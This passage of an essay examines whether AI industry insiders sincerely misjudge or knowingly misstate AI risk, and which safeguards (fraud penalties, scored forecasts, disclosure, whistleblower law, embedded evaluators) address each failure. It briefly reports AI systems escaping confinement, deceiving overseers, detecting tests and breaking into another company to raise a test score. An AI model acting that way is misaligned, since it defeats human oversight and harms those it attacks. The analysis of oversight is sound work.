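Insiders may also sincerely overestimate the danger, since it is flattering to believe that one's work will decide the fate of humanity. Newport, a computer scientist, rejects the view that insiders are cynically using warnings as marketing. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that they are ideologically committed to superintelligence and wrong about it. On his account, they say what they believe, but bias leads them to greatly overestimate the danger.

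The clues to sincerity cannot settle that dispute, which depends on evidence about AI itself. Some of that evidence supports the insiders. They had long warned that AI systems might escape confinement, deceive their overseers and notice when they were being tested, and by 2026 companies were reporting all three. That record is a reason to trust the insiders' later predictions more. But agents that break into another company to improve a test score are far less dangerous than a machine that could kill everyone, and estimates of the risk of extinction depend mostly on steps that nobody has observed.

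### The belief that one's own lab should build it

Some critics distinguish between researchers and their bosses. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode attributes the alarm partly to engineers spooked by their own programs and partly to executives who want sales and favourable laws. The distinction is useful even if one takes the danger seriously. Researchers such as Hubinger and Marks have spoken in a personal capacity, using words a press office would not choose. Executives have to persuade investors, customers and officials, and their tone changes more with the audience.

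Executives also have the strongest reason to believe their company should exist. Altman argued in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how it was handling the technology, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no competitor would be as responsible.

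If the leaders of three companies each believe that their own is the most responsible, at least two of them are wrong in a direction that suits them, which suggests motivated belief. They could defend the weaker claim that each company is better than whoever would take its place, and several could be right. But each new company also added a competitor to the race, and its founder has little incentive to think about that.

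An executive who fears a catastrophe can justify carrying on without lying. Much like Kunda's motivated reasoners, the executive can build a respectable argument from the real possibility that a worse company or China would develop advanced AI first. Coxon thought his colleagues' fear of both was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. A sincere leader could guard against this kind of reasoning by stating in advance what would make the company stop. Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks, but has since withdrawn that pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

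## Which safeguards stop lying and which stop sincere bias

A fraud suit can stop an executive from saying things she does not believe, but it cannot make her accept the evidence in her company's files or commission a study she thinks is pointless. A remedy for one of the three gaps can even widen another. A few safeguards work on several gaps at once, which is especially useful because outsiders often cannot tell whether an expert is lying or sincere.

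| Safeguard | Deception gap | Bias gap | Ignorance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for knowingly false statements | Narrows, because lying costs more | No effect on someone who believes her own words | May widen, because bad results on file become dangerous |
| Discovery and whistleblower protection | Narrows, because outsiders can compare private and public words | Little effect, unless a colleague disagrees | May widen, if staff test less or write less down |
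| Sworn certification | Narrows, because a named person risks prosecution | No effect | Narrows a little, if the signer must swear that she looked |
| Removing or delaying the stake | Narrows, because there is less to gain | Narrows, because she has less reason to want one answer | Narrows a little, because bad news costs her less |
| Blinding, or judging before learning the incentive | Little effect | Narrows, because she cannot lean towards an interest she doesn't know about | No effect |
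| Adversarial review and scored forecasts | Narrows a little, because others can expose a false figure | Narrows, because critics or events reveal the error | Narrows a little, because critics ask for missing tests |
| Mandatory testing and duties to investigate | No effect | Little effect, because she can misread the new result too | Narrows, because the company can't choose not to know |
| Independent evaluation with full access | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |

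### How the safeguards work

Anna believes the risk is 8% but says it is 1%. Penalties give her more to lose if she is caught, and legal discovery and whistleblowers make it more likely that she will be. Sworn certification addresses a different case, in which a press officer writes "1%" without having any opinion about the risk. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and one who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. If an AI executive had to certify a safety claim, they could not leave it to a press officer.

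None of this would change what Beth says, because she believes the risk is 1% and would swear to it. A safeguard against her bias has to act before she forms the belief, or give the evidence to someone without her stake. In the experiments on paid advice, people who judged the products before learning their commission gave less self-serving advice. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let third parties choose the order, and those whose own pay depended on the client's result were more likely to make advisers judge first. An AI company could similarly give reviewers test results without telling them whose model was tested. Clear pass marks should help too, since Kish (2020) reports in *Self-Deception Can Guide Financial Advice* that the commission stopped biasing advice once one investment was plainly better.

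An adversarial reviewer must look for flaws in the reassuring case, which makes it harder for a motivated reasoner to build the credible argument she needs for it.

Scored forecasts work on lying and bias alike. Suppose Beth has to state the chance that a model will escape its test environment this year. An outsider scores her by squaring the distance between her forecast and what happened, counting an escape as 1 and no escape as 0. If the true chance is p and she says s, her average penalty is:

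p(1 − p) + (p − s)²

Part of an expert's average penalty under the Brier score comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The rest depends only on how far her forecast is from the true probability, so a sincere error is penalized as much as a lie of the same size. If the true probability is 20%, her average penalty is 0.160 for saying 20%, 0.174 for saying 8% and 0.196 for saying 1%. These differences are too small for one forecast to reveal much. But over a hundred similar forecasts, about 20 of the events would happen, and an expert who had said 8% each time would have predicted only eight. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction this way.

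Companies must test medicines in trials before selling them. An independent evaluator with full access can address all three gaps by running missing tests, reading the files without a stake in the answer, and comparing the results with what the company tells the public.

### The 1% reassurance under two safeguards

The table shows what happens to the figures in the original example if a fraud penalty works perfectly, and what happens if someone without shares reads the files and persuades Anna of the correct figure.

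| | Before | Fraud penalty | Reading by someone without a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What easily obtainable evidence would show | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| What the evidence in hand supports | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| What Anna privately believes | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| What Anna says in public | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Total error | 29 points | 22 points | 29 points |

The penalty makes Anna honest, but the public still hears less than half the risk that her files support. The second reading corrects her belief, but does not make her state the new figure in public. If she goes on saying 1%, her deception gap grows from 7 points to 19. The second reading does make her easier to prosecute, because she can no longer claim that she misread the files. With both safeguards, she would say 20%.

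Only the study can close the remaining 10-point gap, and it might not if Anna interprets it. She now believes the figure is 8%, which is 40% of what her evidence supports. If she discounted the new result as heavily, she would move only to 12%. A company that has to run tests therefore also needs someone else to interpret them.

### When disclosing a conflict of interest makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that a popular remedy, telling the audience about a financial stake, can make advice worse. They had students estimate the value of six jars of coins after a ten-second look from a few feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and the others earned more if it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators were told about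 it in a note in large type.

Advisers could also earn up to $2 for an accurate private estimate, so the experiment measured something close to a deception gap. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the averages for 147 students. The jars held an average of $18.16.

| | No conflict | Conflict kept quiet | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
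| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the difference between what advisers said and what they believed, while their private estimates hardly moved. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount their advice, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

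The students tended to guess too low, so some inflated advice brought them closer to the truth. Cain describes a second experiment that mostly avoided this problem by using four local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 if they did not disclose it and $255,000 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

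In other experiments, disclosure made advice more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and the people they advised later received feedback that often exposed false advice. In another, clients could impose a penalty that was certain to fall on any adviser who had lied. Doctors and stock analysts can usually defend their advice plausibly, and many believe it, so Cain and Banker expect disclosure to achieve much less in real life.

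They are probably right about real life, but in these experiments the deciding factor seems to be whether anyone can catch the liar. The advisers in the coin experiment were also mostly insincere, judging by their private estimates. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) is an even clearer case. Its advisers knew exactly how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots. Of the advisers who had to disclose their conflict, 67% gave inflated advice, compared with 33% of those who didn't have to. Disclosure therefore backfired even though the advisers giving inflated advice were lying. These experiments are weaker evidence about sincere bias, though it is hard to see how announcing a stake would help a sincere adviser read the evidence better.

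Disclosure worked much better when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, because it led many of them to do so. In a second experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict if they could keep it secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. The people they advised were right 35% of the time with disclosure, compared with 14% without it.

People may also follow advice that they distrust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers earned a reward if someone chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers didn't disclose the reward, 52% of people chose the worse lottery, and when advisers disclosed it, 81% did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they didn't want to deprive the adviser of the reward. In a related experiment, 84% of people followed the advice when the adviser made the disclosure, and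 52% did when a third party made it. Newspaper readers feel no such pressure from an AI executive, but a junior official who deals with the executive's company every week might.

### What changed when researchers had to register their trials

A medical researcher who measures ten outcomes can report whichever one makes the drug look best. She may be cheating, or she may have persuaded herself that this outcome was always the important one. Registration requires her to name the main outcome publicly in advance, so it guards against both without anyone having to judge her sincerity.

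*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were registered before publication, only 2 found a benefit.

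The strongest evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to make that outcome the main one, the later success rate might have been similar to the earlier one.

But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Drug companies may have had fewer effective heart drugs left to find, though Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a move away from comparing drugs with placebos. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before the public registry opened in 2000, so researchers must have registered many of them after work had begun. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but not necessarily most of it.

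### The cost of mistaking a believer for a liar, or a liar for a believer

Suppose a regulator decides that Beth is a liar and threatens her company with a bigger fine for knowingly false statements. Beth is sure of her 1%, so she repeats it. The company's lawyers cannot change her mind, but they can advise her colleagues to be more cautious about commissioning studies. They can also advise them to put less in writing, as some General Motors staff thought their lawyers wanted. The threat would not change Beth's bias gap and might widen the ignorance gap. It could also deprive a future court of memos needed to convict a real liar.

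Replacing Beth might not help either. If her shares caused the bias, the next expert will probably develop it too, unless the company pays that expert differently.

Suppose Anna's employer decides that she is merely biased, sends her on an ethics course and makes her declare her shares. Anna already knows that the risk is higher than she says, so she learns nothing useful from a lecture on unconscious bias, and she can use it as an excuse if someone catches her later. A course might still work on a liar with a conscience. Cain and Banker discuss experiments suggesting that disclosure reduces deliberate lying when advisers have a professional norm such as "patients first" in mind. A course seems unlikely to work on people like the Purdue managers who agreed by email not to correct doctors' mistake about OxyContin.

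When nobody can tell whether an expert is lying or sincerely biased, the best choice is usually a safeguard that works on both, such as removing the stake, fixing the test in advance or letting an outsider see everything. SB 53's rule on statements has a similar advantage because it requires a company to be both honest and reasonable. But these safeguards also delay honest, unbiased experts and put them under suspicion.

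### Whistleblower rules for AI companies

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers employed by frontier AI developers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. Other employees, such as sales engineers, have to rely on older, more general laws.

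Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object that SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if the danger could reach the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Most other state laws, though not New York's, protect only people who report lawbreaking, so they are little use when the danger is legal. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud, so an employee who thought an AI company had lied to investors would have some protection for reporting it.

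In August 2026 the United States still had no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would offer nearly the same protections and cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues support both proposals but think they leave gaps.

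An employee who knows that a monitoring system has failed can contradict a press release that praises it. Whistleblowers are less useful against a bias that everyone in the company shares, because nobody sees anything to report. Staff also need rules that are clear enough to follow. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed, asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

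### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The company has since given employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets METR see the evidence and publish conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

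In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check several things, including whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

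Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

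These limits weaken the safeguard most against deception. Assessors with access to unreleased models, training data and test results can reread the company's evidence and run tests it skipped, which helps with the bias and ignorance gaps. But they need messages and unsupervised conversations with staff to find out what staff privately believe, and without those they will struggle to detect a deception gap.

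Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), partly make up for this. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. An attestation puts the company on record, much as sworn certification does, but without the oath. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

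The other main objection is that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. A paid evaluator could be honest and still acquire the bias it is meant to correct, as the mock auditors did in the laboratory.

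The evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and both companies link them to a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Congress may make some of this compulsory. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a proposal for audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a duty of care, which could oblige companies to look for dangers. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and safety groups have urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

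### Risk reports, advance commitments and shares

A company's published risk report helps against lying because whistleblowers and courts can compare it with the company's internal papers. It does less about sincere bias, because the people who write it usually work for the company and often own its shares. An outside review can help with bias. For example, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year.

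The closest equivalent to trial registration is a commitment, made before testing, about which results would stop a release. Large developers' published safety frameworks contain some such commitments, and SB 53 requires the companies to follow them. But a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to halt development. Companies argue that they need this freedom because the science changes quickly. It does, but a researcher who changes her main outcome after seeing the data might give the same reason. A useful compromise would let companies change the rules for future models but not for one they have already begun to test.

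Companies have mostly not yet tried keeping large shareholdings away from the people who decide on model releases. Anthropic has required this independence of its evaluators, who should not own its shares, but not of its executives. In 2023 it set up a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors, but directors do not usually decide whether a particular model is ready. A company could give that decision to a safety officer who has a fixed salary and the power to refuse a release. Delaying the payment of shares for several years would be a weaker safeguard, and it would add no incentive to avoid extinction, which would make the shares worthless whenever they were paid.

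One objection is that people without shares may know less about the models or care less about the company. A more serious one is that money is only part of the stake. Someone who joined an AI company because she thought it should win the race would still want to release the model after giving up her shares.
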